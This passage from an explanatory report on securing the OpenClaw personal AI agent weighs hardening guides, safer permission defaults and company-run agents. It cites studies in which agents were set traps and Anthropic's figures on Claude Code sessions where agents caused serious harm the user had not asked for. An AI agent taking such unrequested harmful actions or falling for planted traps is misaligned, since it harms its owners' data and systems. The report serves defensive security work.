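IMDA accepts that owners have to trade some safety for usefulness, but it says that accepting the risk "should be an intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked defaults. An owner who has never opened the settings fails this standard, even if their permissions are identical to those of someone who considered what could go wrong and chose to go ahead. IMDA doesn't regard every informed choice as wise, though, since it still advises individuals to keep sensitive personal data away from OpenClaw.

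### Guides, defaults and company-run agents

The available remedies address different causes.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening guides | Owners who don't know the risks | The owner still has to do the work and accept a less capable agent |
| Safer defaults | Owners who never change the settings | People switch back if the agent stops doing what they want |
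| Company-run agents | Owners who can't or won't maintain a secure setup | The owner has to trust the company and accept its limits |

Hardening guides already exist for beginners. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) is written for people such as students and office workers. It explains seven kinds of risk in basic terms and includes a skill that can save the reader some work. IMDA's guidance goes further, recommending, for example, that users send the agent's outgoing traffic through a proxy that enforces rules and restore the whole system from a clean copy if the agent behaves strangely. It also warns against leaving an agent with elevated privileges unsupervised for long periods, though many people want to use one that way.

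A guide like this helps people who have already decided to be careful. Advice was already plentiful, with 543 suggestions on Reddit, so more will probably do little for owners who find the measures tedious. Akhond and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and argue that developers should build the protections into the agent instead of leaving them to users.

A safer default protects people who never read a guide, but the `messaging` profile shows that the default also has to leave the agent useful. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a more promising design called ConLeash. Its "Always Allow" option applied only within a particular boundary, such as a limited set of resources, whereas the ordinary version allowed everything the tool could do. Participants used the option more with ConLeash, yet granted narrower permissions. The study had only 16 participants, but it shows how a design can make the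 convenient choice less dangerous without asking people to be more careful.

Automatic review is another default that keeps the agent working. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in users and tasks may explain some of the gap. OpenClaw offers a similar reviewer for commands and recommends it for businesses, but doesn't require it, saying, "We are not forcing that switch yet."

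Company-run agents take most of these choices away from the owner. In February 2026, AI.com promised a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skill. Willison (2026) thought it looked like "vaporware" because people could only reserve a name at the time. Other companies, including OpenAI, have since released agents that run on the company's own systems.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) offers evidence that a managed agent can be safer without being less useful. It compared a consumer agent called Fo with OpenClaw as installed. Fo completed 71% of the errands that both attempted, and OpenClaw completed 42%. In runs that set a trap for the agent, Fo kept the user's trust 94% of the time and OpenClaw 74%. The comparison favoured Fo in some ways, because OpenClaw ran without the researchers' instructions and lacked some of the tools the errands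 called for.

A company can also fix a flaw for all its users at once, but it decides which services the agent can use and may hold a lot of private data. The agent may still have all three parts of the trifecta, with the company's safeguards instead of the owner's.

This will suit people who mainly want help with email and appointments. Hobbyists who enjoy choosing the model, writing their own skills and sending an agent to Moltbook will find it a poor substitute, and will probably keep running their own agents. The most useful changes for them are defaults that limit the damage without getting in the way.
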